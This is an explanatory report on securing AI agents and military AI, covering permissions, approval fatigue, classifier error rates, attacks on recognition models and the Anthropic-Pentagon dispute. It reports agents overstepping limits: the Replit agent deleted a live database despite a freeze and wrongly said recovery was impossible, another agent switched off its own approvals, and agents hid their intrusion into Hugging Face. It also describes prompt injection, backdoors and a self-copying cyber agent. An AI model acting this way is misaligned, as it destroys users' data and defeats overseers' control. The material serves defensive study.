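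Short-lived credentials are less convenient. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, lists task-by-task permission as an open research question in its brief *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), because people value agents for recurring jobs such as daily calendar updates. For a job that never varies, the software that starts the agent could request a new credential each morning without involving the user.

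Against prompt injection, limiting what a credential allows matters more than making it expire quickly. A key that expires after 15 minutes is nearly useless to a thief who finds it in a log the next day, but an agent can still use it to follow an injected instruction within those 15 minutes. Tokens that work only with a secret held by the agent's software likewise protect against copying but not against prompt injection, because a misled agent has both the token and the secret.

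Two further precautions take little effort. The software that runs the tool can add the credential itself, so that the credential never enters the context window and the model can't be tricked into repeating it. The software should also check permission at every call. In another of the agencies' invented examples, a support agent's software checks permission only once, at start-up. An attacker who later takes over a scheduling component exploits that old decision to reach customers' accounts.

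### Actions that run freely, need approval or are barred

The agencies advise sorting actions by their likely impact and whether they can be reversed. They say the system's designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval.

An owner can usually let an agent read data and make easily reversed changes without approval. Claude Code's auto mode, for example, lets the agent search files and edit them inside the project folder, where version control keeps the earlier copies. Approval suits actions that are rare, important and simple enough for the approver to judge. An owner should bar an action if it could do serious harm and the agent has no regular need for it. Nobody can then approve it by mistake, but a person has to do it by hand when it is needed.

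Prohibitions have to be enforced in software. Many developers instead write rules for their coding agent in a text file called CLAUDE.md, which Claude Code reads as instructions. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) compares such security rules with the product's built-in controls. A classifier found a matching control for 16.6 percent of the rules, but when people checked a sample, only about 35 percent of its matches were correct, so the true share may be nearer 6 percent. The classifier tended to count a match whenever a rule mentioned a command or file that a control could block, even if the control couldn't express the whole condition. "Never commit secrets" is one such rule. A permission setting can block a command or a folder, but it doesn't inspect what a file contains, so the owner would need a separate scanner to find secrets.

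### Limits on amount, rate and recipients

Some actions happen too often for a person to approve each one. The Frontier Model Forum suggests letting a mail agent send messages only to approved recipients, and the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend rate limits that interrupt long-running tasks.

For payments, the owner can calculate the worst case. If a single payment may not exceed $m$ dollars, the agent may make $r$ payments a day, and staff review them every $d$ days, then the most it can misdirect before anyone looks is

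$$L = m \times r \times d.$$

If a system can make ten payments a day of up to \$200 each, and the payments are reviewed weekly, an attacker could take at most \$14,000 between reviews. Limiting only the size of each payment would not cap the total, because an attacker could split a large sum into many small payments. Daily reviews would reduce the maximum loss to \$2,000 without blocking any legitimate payment.

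### Why approval often fails

The most common problem is the number of approval requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93 percent of permission prompts, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) puts the figure at 97 percent. A high rate proves little by itself, since most of the commands were probably safe. But nearly half of active command-line users had also written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off.

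Anthropic paid for an experiment that gives stronger evidence. In it, 1,053 professional testers worked on coding tasks without knowing which behaviour the researchers were measuring. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 percent, and adding the testers' refusals would have stopped only six more.

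Anthropic sells the product that did better. The testers were also not protecting their own code, so people may be more careful at work. The decline during a session is harder to dismiss. The NIST staff compare it to an older attack in which a thief floods someone's phone with login requests until the victim accepts one.

People seem to give more thought to one question about a whole task than to fifty about its steps. Claude Code users rejected 39 percent of the plans it showed them before starting work, though some of those plans were probably unhelpful rather than dangerous.

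Approval can also fail because the agent writes the request. An agent that has followed an injected instruction might describe an email to the attacker as a routine reply. TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* lists people's excessive trust in agents among ten main risks. Ordinary software should therefore build the approval screen from the tool call, showing the real recipient and the full text. SpruceID, an identity company, told NIST that a request should make sense to someone who sees it with no other context. The NIST staff add that an agent that can ask its user questions can also ask for a password, which no approval screen should accept.

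An approval request may be accurate but omit the consequences of the action. In the PocketOS case, a request to delete a storage volume would have been accurate, but the approver might not have known that the volume held the backups. The approval screen should show whether the target is live or a test copy, how many records will change and whether anyone can restore them.

### An automated approver and its errors

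Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on several plans from 14 August 2026. In this mode, a classifier checks the agent's actions using the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It isn't given the agent's explanations, which could mislead it, or the tool results, which could contain a prompt injection. A fast first stage flags any doubtful action, and a slower second stage checks the flagged actions again.

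The earlier of the two posts gives the error rates at each stage:

| | Ordinary actions wrongly blocked (10,000 real actions) | Overeager actions missed (52 real cases) | Data thefts missed (1,000 synthetic cases) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

"Overeager" here means that the agent went beyond what its user had authorised while trying to help. The second stage cuts interruptions from about 850 to 40 per 10,000 actions, but it misses more dangerous actions. With only 52 real cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be between 9 and 30 percent. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly classed it as something the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" some code has not agreed to let it overwrite the code's history.

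Auto mode's miss rate depends heavily on the cases tested. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports an outside test in which auto mode missed 81 percent of risky actions across 128 deliberately ambiguous scenarios. In Anthropic's work with Apollo Research, a safety company, the miss rate on synthetic attacks fell from 12 to 7 percent after improvements.

Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3 percent of the manually approved sessions and 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so some of the difference may reflect the kind of work they were doing.

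These results suggest that someone who clicks "approve" by habit would be better off using the classifier. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, and an action that must never happen needs a block that doesn't rely on a person or the classifier to judge it correctly.

### The Replit database deletion

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software-business community SaaStr, was building an application with Replit's coding agent. He had declared a freeze and told the agent, in capital letters, to change nothing without permission. According to his posts at the time, the agent still deleted the live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly as many companies. It then told him that he couldn't restore the data, but he tried and the restoration worked.

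Nobody had attacked the system, so a perfect defence against prompt injection would have changed nothing. Lemkin's freeze was only an instruction to the model, like the rules in a CLAUDE.md file. Other controls would have helped in different ways:

- **Separate test data** would have confined the deletion to a copy, provided the agent, unlike the one at PocketOS, could find no credential for the live database. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and announced that the company would separate the two automatically.
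- **Backups** would not have prevented the deletion, but they limit the loss if they are out of the agent's reach and the owner has practised restoring them. Lemkin could recover his data and at first believed that he couldn't, because he had asked the agent.
- **A barred action** would have stopped the command at the database. An account without the right to delete tables gets an error, whatever the agent intends. Lemkin would then have had to make some legitimate changes himself.

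An approval prompt might have worked too, if it had named the live database and hadn't come after dozens of harmless ones.

Backups help less when the harm is to someone else's system. GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026) describes an assistant that booked gym classes further ahead than the rules allowed and removed another customer from a waiting list, a removal it couldn't undo. The assistant's user had not approved either action. The gym's booking system should also have refused both requests.

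### Where the official and industry advice differs

The published advice is consistent on most of these choices. It recommends narrow permissions, human approval for serious actions, and limits that don't depend on the model alone for enforcement. It differs most clearly on which work to give an agent at all. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners say organisations should use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Read strictly, this rules out an assistant that opens patients' mail. The Frontier Model Forum, whose members sell agents, asks owners to weigh security against usefulness.

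The agencies, the NIST staff and the Forum also put different weight on human approval. The agencies want it before any high-impact action, and suggest that several agents should agree on actions of moderate risk. Agents that have all read the same hostile text could make the same mistake, so their agreement is weaker protection than it seems. The NIST staff and the Forum both worry that people will approve requests without checking them, which the Forum calls an "illusion of oversight". An owner can follow both sets of advice by requiring approval only for high-impact actions, so that requests are rare.

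OWASP, a non-profit group that publishes lists of common software weaknesses, offers a catalogue of risks more than instructions. OWASP (2025) links tool misuse and credential abuse to real incidents, so its list is useful for checking an inventory. Auth0, which sells login software, takes the idea of "least agency" from this list, meaning that an owner should limit an agent's freedom to act alone as well as its access.

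NIST has not finished its guidance on identity and authorization for AI agents. In February it published a concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), and *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026) reports more than 600 formal responses. NIST is still asking for comments on the project's page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the page's new term for AI). A vendor that advertises agent identity "to NIST standards" must therefore mean older standards for people and software. The NIST staff think these are a good foundation, while the Forum points out that the standards' designers assumed programs would be predictable.

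An owner can test much of this advice directly:

| Advice | Who gives it | A test |
|---|---|---|
| Give the agent its own identity | Australian Signals Directorate and partners; NIST staff | Run one task, then see whether the logs name both the agent and the person it acted for |
| Let credentials expire | The same | Try the credential again after the job ends |
| Stop the agent from changing its own permissions | Australian Signals Directorate and partners | Tell the agent to do so from an administrator's test account |
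| Send only to approved recipients | Frontier Model Forum | Ask for a message to any other address |
| Have a person approve serious actions | Both of these bodies | Plant a dangerous request among ordinary ones and record whether the approver stops it |

"Least privilege" is harder to test because no measurement shows that a set of permissions is the smallest possible, but the owner can remove one permission at a time and see whether the agent still finishes its work. "Low-risk" has no test, so two organisations could follow the agencies' advice and reach opposite decisions about the same agent.

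### The clinic's permission table

The assistant keeps its own read-only account and a fresh session for each email, as before. Ordinary software holds the credentials and cancels them when the session ends. Staff then settle each action:

| Action | Rule | Limit | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read an incoming message | Runs freely | One message per session; no outside images | A hostile message can affect only its own session |
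| Look up an appointment time | Runs freely | Only the patient whose recorded address matches the sender | A stranger can't ask about other patients |
| Send opening hours or an appointment time in fixed wording | Runs freely | Recorded address only; one reply per message and three per patient a day | At worst, a patient receives her own details without asking |
| Send a reply in the model's own words | Needs approval | The screen shows the original message, the recipient and the full draft | Nobody can recall bad advice once a patient has read it |
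| Send appointment details to any other address | Needs approval | The receptionist first phones the number on record | The software can't tell whether a new address is really the patient's |
| Change a patient's recorded address | Barred | Staff use their own accounts | A false address would defeat the two rules that rely on it |
| Book, move or cancel an appointment | Barred | The account is read-only | One email could otherwise empty a day's schedule |
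| Open test results or reasons for visits | Barred | The account can't see them | The assistant doesn't need them to answer questions about times |
| Change permissions, approval rules or logs | Barred | Only the manager's account can | AgentForger switched off the approvals meant to restrain it |

The read rule still exposes the whole message, including any attached test results. The clinic could have the software remove attachments first, but those messages would then have to go to a receptionist.

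If fixed replies handle nine in ten of the clinic's 200 daily messages, the receptionist will have about 20 drafts a day to check. To test the receptionist, the manager could add a draft once a month that has a wrong recipient or dangerous advice, with the software set never to send it. If she approves these test drafts, the clinic should give her fewer drafts to check or bar free-text replies altogether.

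## Connecting AI to weapons and military systems

The clinic's permission table depends on conditions that may not hold in war. The receptionist has time to read a draft, the manager can cut off the assistant's access, and most people who send hostile mail have never heard of the clinic. A weapon's operator may have only seconds to review its action and may lose the radio link needed to stop it. The enemy has money, skill and good reason to study that particular weapon. They may also succeed by making the model misidentify an object, without getting it to follow an instruction.

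### Four military uses

Military AI systems differ in what the model produces and in who decides to attack.

| Use | What the model produces | Who decides to attack | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision support | A summary, a plan or a list of possible targets | A commander | Agent Network, a US project to develop AI agents for battle management |
| Target recognition | A label on something a sensor has detected | An operator who sees the label | An infrared sight that marks vehicles |
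| Autonomous weapon | A choice of target and a command to attack it | A person activates the weapon, but nobody approves the particular strike | A drone that searches an area and attacks whatever fits a target description |
| Cyber weapon | Commands that run on an enemy's computers | A person launches the agent, which may then choose machines itself | ECHOTRIBBLE, a US Army plan |

Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains that the operator of an autonomous weapon may not know exactly what, when or where it will strike. Many military drones are not autonomous in this sense, because a person steers them and decides when to fire. Some autonomous weapons use no AI.

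*Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (Bastian, 2025), a presentation for the US military research agency DARPA, describes gun turrets that use AI to find targets and aim. While an operator approves each shot, the turret only recognises targets, but a change of settings that removes the approval step can turn the same camera, model and gun into an autonomous weapon. A reviewer should therefore find out who can change that setting, and whether an intruder could.

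Decision support can determine whom an army attacks, even though it seems the mildest use. According to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*, the military says that humans make the final decisions. The protection this gives depends on what those humans can check. Suppose a model examines 1,000 vehicles, of which 10 belong to the enemy. It flags 9 of those 10 and wrongly flags 2 percent of the other 990. The model is right about 98 percent of the vehicles, yet about 20 of the 29 it flags are harmless. A commander who approved the list because of the 98 percent figure would attack mostly harmless vehicles.

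If the decision-support system uses a language model, it may also read captured documents, intercepted messages and public posts. The enemy can write all of these, so they are untrusted content, and prompt injection works against this system as it does against office systems.

### The path from sensor to effect

In most of these systems, sensors collect images and signals, which engineers store, sort and use to train a model. The engineers then test the model and send it to a machine in the field. There it receives live data, and its output steers the machine, marks a target or fires a weapon. Bastian marks eight points where an enemy can interfere. The last column of the table adds a possible defence for each.

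| Point | Where the enemy interferes | What he does | A possible defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The scene that sensors record for training | Stages it so that the training data mislead the model | Collect data at many places and times |
| 2 | The sensors | Disturbs or deceives them directly | Compare different types of sensor |
| 3 | The link from the sensors to the data store | Corrupts data on the way | Sign data at the sensor |
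| 4 | The database | Breaks in and alters stored data | Record every change and keep protected copies |
| 5 | The model under development | Alters the model itself | Verify the model's signature before each use |
| 6 | The live data that the fielded model receives | Degrades the feed | Give the machine a safe action for poor data |
| 7 | The fielded model | Probes it to learn how it works or to recreate its training data | Limit who can query it, and plan for captured units |
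| 8 | The scene in front of the fielded model | Shows it an altered object or a hidden trigger | Test with altered objects in field conditions |

**Altered objects** can fool a recognition model because it learns statistical patterns in images and may rely on details that a person would ignore. An enemy can compute and print a pattern, called an adversarial patch, that makes the model mislabel or miss an object. Unlike ordinary camouflage, a patch on a tank would not keep a person from recognizing the tank. A human reviewer can therefore catch this attack, provided they see the original image and not just the model's label.

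**Poisoned data** causes harm earlier, during training. An enemy might add examples that train a backdoor into the model, so that it works normally until a chosen mark appears. A standard accuracy test would miss this because the test images don't contain the mark. The first point on Bastian's list doesn't require a break-in. If every enemy truck in the training images has the same white stripe, the model may learn to rely on the stripe, and the enemy can then paint over it.

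**False sensor signals** can mislead a model even when the model itself is working correctly. For example, a false satellite-navigation signal can give a vehicle the wrong position. Comparing sensors can help a machine detect false signals, but some machines have few sensors to compare. The ground vehicle in DARPA's programme has cameras, thermal imaging, satellite navigation, radar and laser distance sensors. The programme's drone has an ordinary camera and perhaps a thermal one, so it has far fewer ways to check a doubtful image.

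**Model theft** makes the other attacks easier. An enemy can build an approximate copy of a model by sending it many queries, or may obtain the original by capturing a drone. He can then practise attacks on it in private. If thousands of drones run the same model, a trick that works on the captured one will probably work on the rest.

An enemy can also combine attacks. Engineers are adding AI to drones so that they can finish a mission when jamming cuts off the operator. In Bastian's plan for testing such a drone, the attackers first cut off human control electronically, then manipulate the drone's sensor readings to redirect it. An enemy who can jam the operator's link can therefore choose when the drone operates without human supervision.

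### What tests have shown

Researchers have known since at least 2014 that someone who controls a model's input can manipulate its output. Later work confirmed that poisoning, adversarial patches and model theft are possible in principle. But according to DARPA's public page for its *SABER* programme, researchers have usually tested these attacks in simulations or in much tidier conditions than a battlefield, and the "operational security risks of AI-enabled battlefield systems remain largely unknown".

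Laboratory results could overstate or understate the risk of attacks on military AI. DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) notes that researchers in most demonstrations had full control of the data and access to the model's inner workings. A real enemy may have neither, and mud, distance or poor light could spoil an adversarial patch that worked indoors. But most academic studies examined the model alone, and Bastian, who manages SABER, says nobody has fully explored how an enemy could combine physical, electronic and software attacks.

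SABER is meant to find out by building a red team, a group with permission to attack a system in order to expose its weaknesses. Over 24 months, the team attacks existing ground and air systems in two exercises of nine months each. In the first, an autonomous ground vehicle tries to cross difficult terrain while the red team tries to slow it down. In the second, a drone attempts a reconnaissance or strike mission. DARPA scores the red team with

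$$R = \frac{1}{\theta_P P + \theta_T T + \theta_C C}, \qquad P = \frac{N}{B},$$

where $B$ is the system's performance without an attack and $N$ its performance under attack. $T$ and $C$ are the time and cost of creating the attack, put on a common scale, and the weights $\theta$ add up to one.

Suppose the vehicle normally averages 10 kilometres an hour and an attack slows it to 4, so that $P = 0.4$. Suppose also that $T = 0.6$ and $C = 0.4$. If $P$ has half the weight and $T$ and $C$ have a quarter each, $R$ is about 2.2. An attack that takes the same time and money but slows the vehicle to 2 kilometres an hour raises $R$ to about 2.9, an improvement of 29 percent. DARPA wants an improvement of 20 percent by the third experiment of each exercise and 40 percent by the fourth.

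The presentation's version of this score for the drone lists the mission failure rate as $N$ and the success rate as $B$, so a more damaging attack would raise $P$ and lower the red team's score. The formula works as intended only if $N$ is the success rate under attack. Even then, a commander can't use $R$ to judge how safe a weapon is, because it also rises when the red team works faster or more cheaply. The commander would need the speeds and success rates themselves.

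SABER's results will also leave some weapons and attacks uncovered:

- The exercises test models that classify what they sense. They don't test language models that plan or give advice.
- They count only attacks that make the AI fail. Jamming that merely cuts a link, or malware that merely stops an engine, is outside the programme.
- Part of the work is classified, so a lack of published failures would say little about whether the red team succeeded.

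Proposals were due in May 2025, so the full 24 months would end in May 2027 at the earliest.

In 2018 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the US government for Congress, reported that the Pentagon's own testers had found serious cybersecurity flaws in nearly all the weapons under development that they examined between 2012 and 2017. In one test, two people took an hour to get into a system and a day to gain full control of it. A 2021 follow-up found more testing and better guidance, but some contracts still left out cybersecurity requirements. These reports weren't about AI, and their tests are too old to describe today's weapons. They are still a warning for AI projects, because AI weapons also contain the kinds of ordinary software and networks in which the testers found flaws.

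### What GAO found about oversight in October 2026

GAO's report of 14 October 2026 examined how the Pentagon applies its own guidelines for "responsible AI", six tenets from a 2021 memo that stress oversight, verification and real-time monitoring. GAO surveyed officials from 10 of the more than 300 AI projects that the Pentagon is building, according to *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, an NPR story published by KJZZ. The 10 projects include weapons and tools that identify targets, process surveillance and support tactical decisions.

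Most of the ten had taken at least first steps to follow the tenets. But four officials said their projects' requirements weren't aligned with the tenets, and three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment. Six had identified risks in using their systems in the field, which could be a good sign, since a team has to look for risks before it can report any.

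Military Times reports that the Responsible AI Division, which is supposed to help these projects, had filled only 3 of its 10 authorised posts by February 2026. By April, 29 of the 64 efforts in the Pentagon's responsible AI plan remained incomplete. A working council that lets different parts of the military share advice didn't meet from late 2024 until August 2025. It still had no charter setting out who does what or how often it must meet, so GAO warned that it could lapse again.

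The Pentagon agreed to write the charter and address the staffing, but a GAO representative told NPR that it had done neither by 22 October. Pentagon officials had told GAO that they were unlikely to fill the vacancies during a reorganisation. Another GAO recommendation, for a timeline to define and identify the Pentagon's AI workforce, was still open in September 2025.

These findings are good evidence of weak oversight, but they don't show that any of the ten systems is easy to attack, because GAO questioned officials and did not try to deceive a sensor or break into a database. An adversarial patch could still deceive a system whose project followed all six tenets. Ten projects also don't give a reliable rate for more than 300, especially as some of them were at an early stage. The doubt about monitoring matters most for security, because nobody will notice when an enemy begins to deceive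 a fielded system that isn't monitored.

### US rules and the January 2026 strategy

The main US policy on autonomous weapons is the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09. The version issued in January 2023 defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. Such weapons must be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but a person doesn't have to approve every strike. Senior officials must review most such weapons before development and again before fielding, although the deputy secretary can waive the review for urgent military need. Designers must also reduce the chance that an unauthorised party gains control. A contractor relying on these details would need to confirm which version is in force.

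The directive is binding inside the department, but the 2021 tenets are weaker. Alissa Czyz, who directed the GAO review, told NPR that they come from a memo, not a department instruction.

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's artificial intelligence strategy, dated 9 January 2026, shifted the emphasis to speed. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) quotes a heading from it, "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism". Under that heading, Hegseth ordered that every contract for AI services must allow the military "any lawful use" of the system. The strategy also set up seven flagship projects, including Agent Network, which covers work from planning a campaign to carrying out attacks.

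In a speech at SpaceX that month, Hegseth explained why he accepted the risk, saying that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment", according to NPR. "Alignment" here means how well an AI system does what its developers and users intend. But nobody had measured the security risk that imperfect alignment creates. If an enemy can exploit it, the harm may be much greater than the harm from ordinary errors.

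Three Democratic senators, Jack Reed, Mark Warner and Chris Coons, similarly expressed concern in a letter of 21 September that the Pentagon was putting rapid adoption ahead of effective governance.

### AI agents as cyber weapons

The US Army's ECHOTRIBBLE plan would use AI to attack computer networks. Help Net Security's *US Army is developing AI agents that could strike enemy networks* summarises documents that The Intercept obtained. In July 2026, the Army's cyber command and its partners asked companies to propose an agent that could find its own way through a network and "neutralize" targets, which the documents define as disabling them temporarily or permanently, or deleting them.

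In one scenario, someone loads the agent onto a laptop. The agent finds other devices on the same network and makes copies of itself suited to an iPad, an Apple desktop and a Windows computer. Operators can set triggers in advance that determine what it attacks and where. The agent should report back as little as possible and destroy itself when finished, ideally before the victim notices. According to the project page, the agent "must operate with minimal human oversight".

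It isn't known whether a working tool exists. If someone builds one to this description, its owners would find it hard to control, for the same reasons that the enemy would find it hard to detect:

- An agent that rarely communicates may not receive an order to stop. If it enters a network with no outside connection, no such order can reach it.
- An agent that copies itself leaves its owners unsure how many copies are running.
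- An agent that deletes itself may also delete the record of what it did, which investigators would need after a mistake.

Experts told The Intercept that the agents could pass through civilian networks, such as a water utility's, on the way to a target. AI agents have already broken into systems outside their assignment, including those of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. The Army would therefore have to set limits before launch, in code that the model cannot change. These could include an expiry time, a maximum number of copies and a list of permitted networks. Army Cyber Command did not answer questions about how it would prevent unintended damage.

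### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

The demand for "any lawful use" led to a court fight over who may limit a military AI system. US intelligence and defence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon told the company to remove all its usage restrictions. Anthropic dropped most of them but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and the mass surveillance of Americans.

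Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous warfare, given the possible consequences of a mistake. On surveillance, the company said existing law was not written for what AI makes possible. Amodei accepted that the military has the authority to make military decisions, and offered to help it switch to another supplier. Hegseth called the concerns "understandable" but said no supplier would hold a veto over the department.

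On 27 February 2026, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that the company was a supply chain risk. Two courts have since reached different results under two laws. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the two laws define a supply chain risk differently.

| | Federal district court in California, 27 August 2026 | Federal appeals court in Washington, 25 September 2026 |
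|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252 of the code on the armed forces | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
| Who can create the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Why the government acted | To punish Anthropic for its criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Result | The designation was unlawful, and an injunction blocks it | The designation stands |

The California judge noted that the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model and had backed away from its claim that Anthropic could access Claude after delivery. The appeals court ruled two to one that the Pentagon didn't need to show bad intent. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the court's reasoning that the test is "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The majority thought the Pentagon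 could reasonably fear that the company would train Claude to refuse work that the contract allowed.

The appeals ruling lets the Pentagon keep Anthropic's products out of its own systems and its contractors' work for it, but doesn't bar other agencies from using them. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*), arguing that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raises no legal question of broad importance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive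 Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that it would probably agree to a rehearing because it had reversed three similar rulings since 2018.

Neither court decided whether Claude could control a weapon safely. According to the California record, Anthropic's two restrictions were only promises in a contract. The company could not enforce them technically and had no direct view of how the Pentagon used the model. A military that wants to keep a language model from firing weapons therefore has to enforce that limit in its own software and hardware.

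The Pentagon's worry is also practical, because a refusal during an operation could put soldiers in danger. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem. A buyer can test for refusals before deployment by running the model on the full range of authorised tasks, and can keep a fallback that doesn't need the model.

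### Whether to field these weapons now

Supporters of rapid fielding base their argument on the enemy's speed. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, says that "speed defines victory in the AI era". The argument is strong for missile defence, because a person may have no time to approve each shot and the targets are objects in a limited area of sky. It is weaker for choosing targets days in advance, because a commander has time to check the list, and getting the list sooner doesn't help if the targets are wrong.

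Jammed links are a better reason for autonomy. A remotely piloted drone may be useless once it loses its signal, and an operator can't approve a strike that he can't see. But a drone without a link doesn't have to choose its own target. It could return home or continue to a fixed target that a person has already approved. A drone limited in this way can't carry out some missions, such as hunting moving vehicles, but an enemy would gain much less by deceiving its sensors.

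AI weapons may also expose fewer soldiers to danger. Bastian's turrets let operators work at a distance from the gun, and a ground vehicle that drives itself needs no crew on board. But remote control gives much of the same protection. Letting the machine choose whom to attack protects more soldiers only when the link to the operator fails or there are too few operators.

One argument against connecting AI to weapons is that an enemy might capture such a weapon and study its model, or trick it into attacking civilians or its own side. A human soldier can also be fooled, but the rest of the army doesn't usually make the same mistake on the same day. Flaws that researchers found in civilian robots show that a manufacturer can give every unit the same weakness.

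Escalation is a harder risk to assess, and nobody can reliably quantify it. If two armies' systems react to each other within seconds, a false sensor reading could start an exchange of fire before any commander understands what has happened. The risk grows with the weapon's force and range, so a short-range turret that guards a base carries much less risk than a system that can launch missiles across a border.

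Being unable to recall a weapon makes both problems worse. If a weapon keeps operating after losing its link, its operators can't stop it when a target surrenders or a school bus enters the area. A time limit, a boundary on the map and a cap on the number of attacks would restrict the damage without a signal. Satellite navigation can give a false position, so the weapon also needs a second way to check where it is. For now, the case for fielding these weapons is strongest where a person has chosen the target or the weapon can attack only objects in a small, cleared area. It is weakest for weapons that search for people, because a wrong label kills someone and armies have little evidence of how these models behave under attack.

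### International law and the UN talks

International humanitarian law already requires those who use autonomous weapons to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate civilian harm and take feasible precautions. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) warns that these duties are hard to meet with a weapon whose effects are difficult to predict and limit. In the headline of its 18 November statement, *Autonomous weapons* (2026), the ICRC calls on states to "preserve meaningful human control over the use of force".

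The ICRC wants a binding treaty that would ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that directly target people, and would restrict the rest. The ban on unpredictable weapons matters for security as well as law, because a weapon might behave predictably in peacetime tests but become unpredictable once an enemy interferes with its sensors. Tests of predictability should therefore include deliberate attacks.

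States discussed such rules from 16 to 20 November 2026 at a review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that also covers mines and blinding lasers. An expert group had already agreed on elements for an instrument but left open whether it should be binding. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) had urged a one-year mandate to negotiate a binding protocol. It blamed years of delay largely on states that used the convention's consensus rule to block progress.

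The conference ended early on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the expert group instead has two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. The UN disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement", although the Secretary-General had wanted a binding treaty by the end of 2026. Ziegler's *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (2026) was less positive about what the convention's 128 member states had agreed. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity.

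Many governments want more than the conference delivered. In October, 163 states supported a resolution in a UN General Assembly committee that called for negotiations on an instrument. Stop Killer Robots, a campaign that favours a treaty, gives a lower count in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, taken halfway through the Geneva conference. That count covers support for a binding instrument, which is a stronger commitment. Under the consensus rule, however, a few states with advanced weapons programmes can block a protocol even if a large majority supports it.

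## Monitoring a connected system and withdrawing its access

A drone that has lost its radio link can't receive an order to stop. An office agent usually can, but its owner has to notice that something is wrong and then find everything the agent left running. Even AI laboratories struggled with both in 2026. In July, agents OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which noticed the intrusion several days before OpenAI did.

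The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) suggests live monitoring, alerts for unusual or unauthorised behaviour, logs of actions and outcomes, and a way to halt an agent. The owner has to set these up before connecting the agent, because tool calls can't be logged retroactively.

### What to log

A good log lets someone who wasn't there work out what the agent read, what it did next and whose authority it used.

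| Record | What to keep | What an investigator can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Each message, file and tool result, with its source and time | Which text could have steered the agent |
| Tool calls | The tool, every input value and the result, including refusals | What the agent tried and what it achieved |
| Credentials | An identifier for each one used, and the person the agent acted for, but never the secret itself | Which credentials to revoke |
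| Approvals | Who approved, when, and exactly what the screen showed | Whether the approver saw the real recipient |
| Lasting changes | New memories, scheduled tasks, permissions and settings | What could restart the attack |

The agent shouldn't be able to edit or delete any of these logs. CNA's *Anthropic discloses fourth AI hacking incident missed in earlier review* reports that outside investigators found roughly 700 agents in the Hugging Face intrusion, and that these agents often tried to hide what they had done. The clinic's logs would also contain patients' messages, so only a few people should be able to open them.

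Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how the company used AI to reconstruct the intrusion from a log of more than 17,000 events in hours instead of days. It first tried commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the work because the log was full of real attack commands. It then ran an open-weight model, one that anyone can download, on its own machines. This also kept the stolen credentials in the log from leaving the company. An owner who wants to do the same should choose and test a model in advance, and give it no tools, because it will read text that an attacker may have written.

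### What should raise an alarm

Like a filter, an alarm is more reliable when it responds to what the agent does instead of how a message is worded. For the clinic's assistant, the software could alert the manager to:

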